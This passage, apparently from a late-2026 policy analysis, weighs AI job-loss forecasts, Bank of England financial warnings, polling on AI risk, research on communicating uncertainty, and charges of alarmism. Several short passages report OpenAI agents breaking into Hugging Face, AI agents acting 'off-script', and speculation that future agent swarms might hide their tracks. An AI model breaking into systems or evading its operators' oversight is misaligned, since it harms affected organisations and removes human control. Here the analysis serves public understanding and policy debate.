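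The economists also measured how difficult the exposed tasks are in each job, on the assumption that employers will find it harder to hand complex work over to AI completely. About 90 per cent of workers in architecture and engineering were highly exposed, but only 4 per cent were both highly exposed and doing relatively simple versions of the tasks. The workers who looked most vulnerable were concentrated in office support and transport. The assumption about complex work was reasonable in 2024, but better AI would undermine it before any other part of the analysis.

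The council said its method could not predict total employment or the timing of any effects. The method can identify tasks that AI might take over, but not the new kinds of work people will invent. The council cited an estimate that about 60 per cent of work is now done under job titles that did not exist in 1940.

The best-known estimate of jobs at risk from automation dates from 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University calculated that 47 per cent of American employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers had judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated, and Frey and Osborne used those judgements to train a statistical model that scored 702 occupations. Few readers paid attention to the estimate's limits. It covered what technology might be able to do over an unspecified period, perhaps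 a decade or two, and Frey and Osborne said they were not predicting how many jobs employers would actually automate.

Journalists and politicians nevertheless repeated the 47 per cent figure as a forecast that almost half of all jobs would disappear. That forecast has done badly. Biden's economists found that by 2024 the share of working-age Americans in work was close to its long-term high. Frey and Osborne's actual claim, that these jobs could technically be automated, is much harder to test, because people can go on doing an automatable job for years. Frey and Osborne are partly to blame for the confusion, since "at high risk" sounds like a prediction about workers.

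### The IMF's 40 per cent

*AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* (Georgieva, 2024) reported IMF figures showing that almost 40 per cent of jobs worldwide were exposed to AI, and that it might affect about 60 per cent in advanced economies. Roughly half of the exposed jobs might benefit, while employers might need less labour for the other half, which could lower wages and reduce hiring. On these figures, about 30 per cent of jobs in rich countries were at some risk of harm, and much of that harm could be lower pay.

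*Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), the IMF paper behind the estimates, carried a disclaimer that the views in it were not necessarily the IMF's. British ministers had used such disclaimers to distance themselves from a finding, but Georgieva adopted the estimates and was still using the same percentages at the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026. There she called AI a "slow-moving tsunami" and said that it would augment, downgrade or eliminate some 40 per cent of jobs, according to The Business Times' *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (2026).

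A single number that counts both workers who may be promoted and workers who may be dismissed is easy to misread. The People Matters headline *AI threatens 40% of jobs globally* presented every job exposed to AI as threatened, although the article explained that many of these jobs would change without disappearing. The percentages had also stayed the same for almost three years while AI models improved enormously, so they don't track how the danger changes over time.

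The officials who shared the stage with Georgieva responded differently. Ajay Banga, the president of the World Bank, was not convinced that AI would destroy entry-level jobs, and expected most of the disruption to happen in the rich countries that build large models. Tharman Shanmugaratnam, Singapore's president, accepted that demand for new graduates was already falling. He wanted to make the job support that governments introduced during the Covid-19 pandemic permanent and to encourage companies to hire new graduates.

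Three days later, Georgieva (2026) wrote in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that there was so far "no apparent impact on the job market". This is compatible with a tsunami that has yet to arrive. But a newspaper could have quoted either statement accurately that week, and its readers would have come away with opposite impressions depending on which it chose. She also cited IMF research on Asia and the Pacific in which employers' demand had fallen by about 10 per cent in the most exposed occupations, so an effect can evidently be large in some occupations while barely showing in the job market as a whole.

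### Amodei's forecast

Amodei went beyond exposure to forecast unemployment itself, telling Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. A rate of 10 per cent would mean about 17 million Americans out of work, compared with 6.9 million in November 2026. The forecast is hard to score because he said "could" and gave no probability. The five-year period ends in May 2030.

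He also suggested remedies, including a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue each time someone paid to use an AI model and redistribute the money. He acknowledged that this was against his own economic interest. Critics thought he was exaggerating to promote his products.

Trump initially said little about the risk to jobs, according to Axios, which thought the government feared losing ground to China or frightening workers. In January 2026 the president's economists effectively replied to the warnings in detail, while writing about AI and growth in general. They accepted that employment was falling among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as coding and customer service, but noted that other studies had found no link between exposure and unemployment, and that the overall unemployment rate in December 2025 was only 4.4 per cent.

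They also gave a reason why AI might create work. When a resource becomes more efficient to use, people sometimes use more of it, a pattern called Jevons' paradox after the economist who described it for coal in 1865. For AI to raise employment this way, it must make workers much more productive, companies must pass on the savings in lower prices, and customers must buy enough extra. If an accountant can do a tax return in half the time, accountants keep all their work only if people want twice as many returns, or other services that take up the time saved. Whether this happens depends on demand, which is probably less flexible for tax returns than for software.

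The economists' most striking example was radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. A decade later, radiologists have historically high employment rates, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. Hinton had inferred how many doctors hospitals would need from what he expected software to do with a scan. If medical schools had taken his advice, patients would now face a serious shortage. Acting on a premature warning about jobs can do real damage, which is a good reason to dispute the date and the remedy even if the technology is improving as predicted.

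Trump's economists were less convincing on Amodei's main worry, which was AI that could work as independently as a person. They conceded that such AI might break the historical pattern, but left artificial general intelligence outside the scope of their analysis. The same month, Amodei described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". The council had good grounds for doubting his numbers if AI remained a tool that does part of a job. For AI that could do every human task, it cited a 2001 estimate that the economy would grow by 45 per cent a year, but did not estimate what would happen to jobs. Its analysis ended with what Trump was doing to keep America ahead in AI, whereas the Biden council had at least tried to identify vulnerable workers so that governments could help them.

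The most detailed rebuttal came from Anthropic itself. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, described a July essay in which Peter McCrory found that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Unemployment had not risen faster among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates than among everyone else. McCrory thought this was because AI's abilities are uneven. There is no occupation in the government's database for which Claude handles every task, and experts get better results from it because they can catch its mistakes. He did not expect AI to make unemployment "noticeably higher a year from now." He mainly disputed the timing, since he conceded that AI which automated innovation itself could lead to something much more extreme. His forecast is easier to test than his boss's because it has a deadline of July 2027.

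Amodei's own position shifted. In May 2026 he said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone does the remaining 10 per cent and becomes about ten times as productive. That keeps everyone employed only if customers want about ten times as much of what they produce. A month later he argued that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. Forecasters can change their minds when the evidence changes, but almost any jobs report will offer some support to someone who has predicted both mass unemployment and a huge increase in productive work.

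### What the job market showed by late 2026

In November 2026, eighteen months after Amodei's interview, unemployment in the United States was 4 per cent. It had been 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). Employers had almost 7.4 million vacancies, the most in more than two years, mostly in white-collar sectors such as finance and insurance. "The AI Jobspocalypse this is not," said Bill Adams, a bank economist quoted in Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026), though he thought AI was holding back hiring in some industries. In one week in late November, 181,000 people made a first claim for unemployment benefits, the fewest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026).

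Ordinary forecasters had also been too gloomy. Economists surveyed at the end of 2025 expected unemployment to stay elevated through almost all of 2026, partly because AI investment was producing growth without much hiring, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans facing a tough job market in 2025 won’t get a break* (2025). One expected the rate to rise a little further before falling.

The strongest evidence on the other side concerns the young workers whom Trump's economists mentioned. In 2025, three Stanford researchers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment was falling among people starting out in the most exposed occupations. Their August 2026 update put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those occupations 19 per cent below that of their peers. Its title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so the researchers would probably agree with McCrory about the workforce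 as a whole. He accepted that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had softened.

Both findings can be true because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. If 300,000 of them lost their jobs and could not find others, the unemployment rate in a national labour force of 170 million would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. That is easy to miss because the rate moves by a tenth of a point in an ordinary month. The Stanford figure is much more informative than the national rate for a 23-year-old programmer. But it measures a gap between groups, and some of the young people missing from exposed occupations may be working elsewhere.

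The unemployment figures also capture layoffs better than they capture a drop in entry-level hiring. Statisticians assign unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but never got hired does not appear among unemployed programmers, so McCrory's comparison could show no harm even if companies had stopped recruiting beginners. The unemployment rate excludes anyone who has given up looking for work.

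This second effect was probably important in 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026), the American labour force shrank by about 1.04 million in a year. The number of unemployed people fell by only about 0.9 million, so slightly fewer people were in work than a year before, according to the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. The separate survey of employers shows a modest average gain of 67,000 jobs a month. Economists thought retirements and tighter immigration explained much of the fall in the labour force. Neither is caused by AI, but both can keep unemployment low without strong hiring, so a 4 per cent rate does not prove that hiring is strong.

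People who fear for jobs prefer to cite layoffs that companies attribute to AI. Financial Express' *IMF warns, AI could hit 40% of jobs worldwide* (2026) reports that American employers announced 116,175 of these from January to August 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The eight-month total is small compared with ordinary turnover, equal to about 7 per cent of the roughly 1.6 million layoffs employers made in October alone. The growth was also uneven, with fewer than 3,500 of the cuts announced in August.

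Companies also have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since it sounds better to investors than weak sales. Critics call this "AI washing". Job losses caused by AI can also go unreported, because a company that stops replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce. In November Procter & Gamble and Allstate linked large cuts to AI, at least by implication. Andy Challenger, of the firm that keeps the count, thought this might mean the practice was spreading beyond technology companies.

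Building data centres is meanwhile creating jobs. American factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms 95,000 between January and October, after both had cut jobs in 2025. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) attributes part of the improvement to the AI boom. These jobs help keep unemployment low, but they do little for graduates who hoped to work in an office. They also depend on investors continuing to pay for data centres, which was one of the Bank of England's worries.

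### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England must assess risks to the financial system twice a year. In July 2026 its Financial Policy Committee warned that a fall in the value of AI companies could spread from American markets and reduce Britain's GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points (LBC (2026), *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns*). It also warned that frontier models were getting better at exploiting flaws in software. At the end of August the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, told G20 members that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald (2026), *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

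The Bank of England went further in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. The committee wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and in groups. It also said that cyberattacks and technical failures were becoming "a more prominent threat to financial stability", and that financial firms were increasingly relying on the same technologies and suppliers. Central banks rarely discuss the alignment of AI agents. The report was published three days before the date on the AI Security Institute directors' letter to the prime minister.

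Most of the Bank of England's warning about AI was nevertheless about debt. The large technology companies that build data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The committee described the financing as increasingly "complex, circular and opaque". Georgieva had explained in October that it is circular because large technology companies invest in AI developers, which then buy computing power from them, so trouble at one firm can quickly reach the others.

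An impressive new AI model can reassure shareholders and alarm the people who protect payment systems, because banks become easier to attack as AI gets better at hacking. If AI instead earned less than investors expected and the boom collapsed, unemployment could rise sharply in an ordinary recession. Many people would wrongly take this as proof that Amodei had been right about automation.

On the day of its November warning, the Bank also set out plans to reduce the capital that some British lenders must hold, Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. A sceptic might conclude that the Bank did not believe its own warning. The committee's defence was that British banks had been resilient, and more capital would not restart a payment system that attackers had shut down. But capital protects a bank against losses in a market crash, so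 the decision is harder to reconcile with what the committee wrote about AI debt.

The Bank's leaders had clearer ideas about how to handle the models themselves. In June Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, signalled that finance would need rules written specifically for AI. Existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", she said in Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026), and it was unrealistic to expect a person to check everything an agent does. In November Bailey called for more international cooperation, especially with China, to test models before and after release.

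Andy Burnham's response to the AI Security Institute four days later overlapped with this, since he wanted independent experts to check developers' work and world leaders to agree on it at the G20. He did not dispute the Bank's assessment, but he was much less specific about employment, which none of his four guardrails mentioned. He offered people worried about losing office jobs only a general promise that AI would serve the public good, while the Bank's staff could point to proposals for testing models and regulating agents.

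## Does the public believe the warnings?

Most Americans think AI is bad for society and want the government to keep it under control, but in the November 2026 midterm elections they cared more about the economy. Politicians can find a poll to support almost any position, because AI polls measure at least four different things: how worried people are, how likely they think a catastrophe is, how much AI matters to them compared with other issues, and whether they want rules. Someone can be very worried about AI, doubt that it will kill everyone, favour a new law and still vote based on grocery prices.

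### Concern

Public concern about AI has grown since 2021. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life, up 13 points in four years, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned (Daily Kos, *Where do people fit into an AI future?*, 2025). In December 2025, 63 per cent of 1,001 registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years (Fox News, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). By October 2026, 64 per cent of Americans in an AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing "too fast" and only 8 per cent "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

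Survey results depend heavily on which answers people can choose. BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) describes a 2025 Gallup survey that offered two. AI was either "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements", which people would learn to use to improve their lives, or it was very different and "threatens to harm humans and society". Americans split 49% to 49%. The Pew survey of the same year also let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and those who were mainly concerned outnumbered those who were mainly excited by five to one. A journalist could accurately report either that the country was evenly divided or that it was overwhelmingly worried. Gallup's question also has no good answer for someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology that will do a lot of harm.

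People also tend to view AI more favourably in their own lives than in general. In November 2025, half of the 1,005 voters in Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* thought it was good for their daily life, but only 37 per cent thought it was good for society. These views are compatible, since a chatbot's usefulness for writing emails is very little evidence about whether a later model might escape its developer's control.

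Gallup found that 71 per cent of people who used generative AI every day considered it just another advance, compared with 35 per cent of people who never used it. Perhaps using AI reassures people, or perhaps worried people avoid it. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because adults under 30 were the heaviest users in Gallup's survey but the most negative age group in an October 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 65 per cent of them called AI bad for society in that poll.

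### How likely people think a catastrophe is

Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) found in July 2023 that about three in four American voters, Democrats and Republicans alike, believed AI "could eventually" threaten the existence of the human race. In an October 2026 poll by ABC, the *Post* and Ipsos, 33 per cent of Americans said there was a "high risk" of AI causing human extinction.

The change in wording explains the drop of more than half much better than a real decline in fear of extinction does. Anyone who can't rule out a disaster will probably agree that it "could eventually" happen, whereas agreeing that there is a "high risk" means judging how big the danger is. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents broke into another company and the heads of several AI companies asked for a slowdown, which would probably have increased fear. The 2023 poll was also conducted for the Artificial Intelligence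 Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution.

The newer question is better but still vague, because it gives no date and people may disagree about what counts as a high risk. One person might call a 5 per cent chance of extinction high because the outcome is terrible, while another might use the word only for something more likely than not. The 33 per cent figure therefore can't be compared with an expert's probability, and it doesn't mean that a third of Americans expect to die.

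Americans were much more worried about more immediate dangers than about extinction. In the same poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack into secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62 per cent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions. For CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, just after President Trump had called the danger from AI a hoax. Most of them worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use models to harm others.

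The public, like the White House, put hacking first, but it did not dismiss loss of control as Trump did. Party affiliation probably affects the answers more than it used to. In October 2026, 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 per cent of Republicans. The 2023 poll found no such gap, but its wording was different, so the gap may not be new.

### Priority and support for rules

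About 8 in 10 adults in the October AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. When AP-NORC asked registered voters about priorities for the next Congress, only about 4 in 10 called new AI laws a high priority, according to Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*. About 8 in 10 said the same of lowering the cost of living, and roughly 7 in 10 of ending the war with Iran.

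The two groups of respondents differ too little to explain a 40-point gap. Almost nobody opposes human control of AI when a pollster asks about it on its own, but when asked what Congress should do first, people have to weigh it against other concerns, such as their rent. The first question is also about a goal and the second about a law, and someone can want the goal while doubting that Congress would write a good law.

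Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that in October, 44 per cent of registered voters said AI was "very important" to their vote. That put it 11th out of 16 issues, just behind abortion and gun policy. The economy was first, at 84 per cent. AI was very important to 54 per cent of voters who preferred Democratic candidates and 34 per cent of those who preferred Republicans.

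Most Americans say they want caution on AI. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. Respondents had to choose between caution and winning a race. When CBS News asked about the two separately, most people wanted AI development to slow down, and most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Very few wanted to stop development altogether. Both could happen only if China slowed down too, so a president could claim public support for promising either to win the race or to slow it down.

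The British and international figures in Axios' article are much older. In 2023, 62 per cent of British adults wanted laws and regulations on the use of AI. In a KPMG study published that February, 71 per cent of people across 17 countries thought regulation was necessary. These surveys came before the Bletchley summit, so they can't reflect the British public's reaction to the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions or to the letter from AISI's directors.

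### Whom people trust

Americans don't trust AI companies to regulate themselves, and they don't have much trust in anyone else to do it. In the 2023 poll, 82 per cent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Three years later, CBS News found that people still tended to doubt that the companies would manage AI responsibly on their own, and thought companies and government should share the job.

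When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent chose state governments and 24 per cent chose Congress. These differences are within the poll's margin of error, so none of the three had a clear lead. Only 11 per cent chose the president.

In October 2026, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. In a University of Massachusetts poll that IBTimes UK cites, 23 per cent thought he had handled it well and 57 per cent poorly. Yet few people thought either party had an advantage on AI, so Democrats had not gained much trust from his unpopularity.

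The KPMG study put people's confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI at 45 per cent in Britain, 47 per cent in Japan, 49 per cent in the United States, 70 per cent in India and 86 per cent in China. The Chinese figure may be too high, because people there may be reluctant to criticise their government to a pollster. The British figure was low given that the government was about to present itself as a world leader in AI safety.

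All these questions are about companies and politicians, so they don't show whether people would believe a government laboratory such as AISI, or the scientists who write the *International AI Safety Report*, if a company or a president contradicted them. A minister would find that more useful to know before publishing an official warning.

### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Exit polls show that AI mattered to many voters, mainly because of the data centres companies are building to run it. More than half of voters said AI data centres were a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities opposed having one in their community, nationally and in every Senate battleground.

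But voters could name as many major factors as they liked, and about nine in ten also named government corruption and the cost of living. When they had to pick the most important issue, voters put the economy first and the state of democracy second, though Republicans put immigration second (CBS News, 2026).

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, estimated that AI was "maybe the fourth or fifth most significant driver" of the voters' backlash. He cited no exit poll, and CBS's results do not support such a precise ranking. He also wants Congress to slow AI development, so he has a reason to hope AI was an important issue.

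His estimate could still be right, because an issue that few people rank first can decide an election if enough voters switch sides over it. CBS found that most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but many of them would have done so anyway in a year when Trump was so unpopular. Most Republicans also opposed data centres, but Republicans still voted mainly for their own party. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centres central to their campaigns and won, but many other Democrats won too. Comparing similar districts with and without a proposed data centre would give better evidence.

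Opposing a data centre is also different from believing a warning about frontier AI. Earlier CBS polling found that much of the opposition came from worries about the environment and resources, and a voter worried about her local water supply may have no opinion about recursive self-improvement. The attitudes are still connected, since people who thought AI did more harm than good were more likely to oppose data centres.

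### Why policy lags behind opinion

If most Americans want AI to slow down, the simplest reason Congress has passed so little is that legislators lose few votes by ignoring a wish that ranks 11th. They could lose many more by neglecting the cost of living.

The public also agrees on less than the headline figures suggest. It wants caution but is divided over who should be in charge, and many people also want to beat China. A legislator drafting a specific bill, such as one requiring companies to get a licence, would have to settle questions that the polls leave open. Wiblin cites a result that four in five Americans would keep safety rules even if the rules slowed development. This is stronger evidence because it includes a drawback, but slower development is rather abstract, and people might answer differently if the drawback were a delay to a cancer drug.

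Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House, by Wiblin's count. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Trump has softened his language about guardrails since the election, which may make a veto less likely, but he has not said which rules he would accept.

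Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably within reach but that a supermajority for strong rules is not. He suggests attaching AI measures to bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill. He also thinks narrower measures, such as making companies protect their models from Chinese theft, could attract large majorities in both parties. Those narrower measures would be worth having, but they fall far short of the slowdown that most people tell pollsters they want.

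### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

British technology minister Paul Scully complained in 2023 that talk of extinction crowded out everything else. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) partly tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first involved 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

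The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were "within the next ten years", and how significant they would be.

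The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them even rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. The second experiment gave some sign of distraction, because extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests and did not recur in the larger third experiment, so it was probably chance.

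In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Similarly, far more people in the October 2026 poll saw a high risk of hacking or job losses than of extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, in which fear of one danger pushes out fear of another. But Scully and the Lords committee that later criticised the government's priorities were mainly worried about what officials and politicians do. Ministers have limited money and time, so they may have to choose between dangers that a survey participant can rate as equally serious. The participants also read only five headlines, once, which is quite different from following years of news coverage.

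Stories about extinction may also fail because they don't hold people's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such messages have not produced sustained public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They think concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Two of the paper's authors work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group. The paper appeared before the incidents of summer 2026, which gave campaigners a real example of AI agents acting without orders.

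### How readers interpret uncertainty

AISI's directors told the prime minister that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. Officials often fear that admitting such uncertainty will make people stop listening. The evidence suggests that the effect depends on how they word the admission.

The most useful study is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). In its first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, the number of tigers in India, or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and others read instead that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

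On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 when uncertainty wasn't mentioned, 4.31 when the range was given, and 3.51 when the uncertainty was stated verbally. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. The verbal statement reduced trust in the writers of the report much less, from 4.55 to 4.19, and had no significant effect on trust in the source in three later experiments. Across all four experiments, which involved 4,249 people, verbal statements reduced trust in the numbers more than three times as much as ranges did.

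The researchers then tested a range on the live BBC News website in October 2019, telling some readers that unemployment had risen to an estimated 3.9 per cent, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The 1,531 participants trusted the figure and the statisticians about equally whether or not they saw the range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment with 10,519 people, using Covid-19 statistics, in which a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

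Another disadvantage of words is that readers disagree about what they mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, officially defines its probability words. "Very likely" means a probability above 90 per cent, for example, and "very unlikely" means below 10 per cent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois what probabilities the IPCC's scientists had in mind in 13 sentences. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent. Giving people a table of the definitions helped only a little. Putting the numbers next to the words in the sentence helped more, cutting the share of estimates outside the official range from 53 to 41 per cent.

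The same thing happens in other languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Every sample interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50 per cent than the scientists intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27 per cent of people read the terms as the IPCC did, rising to 40 per cent when they also saw the numbers.

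Readers underestimate dangers that scientists call very likely and overestimate those they call very unlikely. In the Illinois experiment, the typical reader who saw no numbers in the text took "very unlikely" to mean a 33 per cent chance, though one of the three sentences that used the phrase contained a double negative, which may have confused people. Still, when British government scientists wrote in 2023 that many experts considered an existential catastrophe from AI highly unlikely, some readers may have been left more frightened than those experts were.

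The directors' phrase has both problems. It admits uncertainty in words, which on the evidence of van der Bles and colleagues would probably lower trust in the claim more than trust in the directors. It also gives no probability and, unlike the IPCC's reports, no definitions that readers can look up. One reader might take "could" and "highly uncertain" to mean a 5 per cent chance of losing control, while another might take them to mean an even chance.

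None of these experiments was about AI, however. Van der Bles and colleagues tested measurable facts, such as the number of unemployed people, and they acknowledge that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to deal with. The IPCC's sentences come from a much older science with far more data. The participants were also members of the public, whereas a prime minister can phone the directors and ask what they meant.

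Lower trust is also not always a bad result. The directors said they were highly uncertain, so it was sensible for readers to believe the claim less firmly. Adding a percentage would not have been enough to solve the problem, because a number with little evidence behind it can make an estimate seem better informed than it is. The directors could more easily have given ranges for things AISI had measured, such as the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete.

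## What does it mean to call a warning alarmist, and when is the charge sound?

A warning is alarmist if it overstates how likely, near or severe a danger is, which people can check. But critics of AI warnings also use the word for complaints that could hold even if the warning were accurate. They may mean that the disaster is close to impossible, that it is too distant to act on, that talking about it draws attention away from harms already happening, that acting would do more harm than good, or that the people giving the warning are panicking. A politician can call a report alarmist without saying which of these he means. Rishi Sunak and Andy Burnham both said they didn't want to be alarmist, and neither identified a claim that went too far.

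### Too unlikely

In The Independent's *Artificial intelligence warning over human extinction labelled ‘publicity stunt’*, Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, responded to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. She called the danger a "science fiction fantasy" and said that, given what we know about technology now, the probability of AI wiping out humanity is "close to zero".

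The psychologist Steven Pinker has a more developed argument for a low chance of AI exterminating humanity. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and running experiments. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has put the chance at between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker (2026) in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans.

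Alexander answers only half of Pinker's argument. A program cleverer than any biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow, and Alexander's line of ever-better models doesn't remove that limit. But the limit is mostly on speed, and it matters less for loss of control than for extinction. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 as well coordinated and persistent, but not superhumanly intelligent. Pinker's point is therefore stronger against the most extreme scenarios than against what AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister.

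Many critics add that earlier predictions of doom failed. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) emphasizes this pattern, but even it accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be considered separately.

### Too distant

Wachter also said that the disaster "may or may not happen in a couple of hundred years" and that nobody could do anything meaningful about it so far ahead. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the same week, Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023) made the related point that a global priority ought to be urgent as well as important. This is a strong objection where a danger really is remote, since nobody in 1826, for example, could have written useful safety rules for nuclear power stations.

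Events in the summer of 2026 badly weakened the premise. An editor who usually disagrees with liberals wrote in The American Conservative's *The Left Is Right About AI* that AI agents going off-script had moved from speculation to "established fact". Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She doubted people would get another warning as clear, because future swarms might hide their tracks better and companies might cover for them.

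"More than halfway" is a feeling rather than a measurement, and OpenAI did contain its agents. We can learn little from the incident about how far off a threat to humanity might be. But a couple of hundred years now looks like a very poor estimate of when AI systems might first act against their operators' wishes. Distance matters only in comparison with how long it takes to prepare, so a danger twenty years away is urgent if a workable treaty would take twenty-five.

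### Crowding out present harms

Wachter mainly complained that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from bias, discrimination and environmental damage, which researchers can measure today. The science writer Philip Ball went further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), arguing that politicians and journalists have let the AI industry decide what the argument is about. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, supported him in Prospect's *Letters* (2026) with examples of people already harmed by automated systems. Supermarkets have blacklisted innocent shoppers after facial recognition errors, an algorithm has put younger patients at a disadvantage in the queue for liver transplants, and councils have suspended people's housing benefit because software flagged them as possible fraudsters.

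It is a separate question whether talk of extinction is what deprives Chaggar's claimants of attention. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that such talk distracts individual readers, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open its effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Chaggar's claimants depend on all three.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the complaint that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. To support this complaint, a critic has to show that the hype occurred, that talk of extinction caused it, and that it led people to neglect the harms. The second step is doubtful, because a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people worry about extinction.

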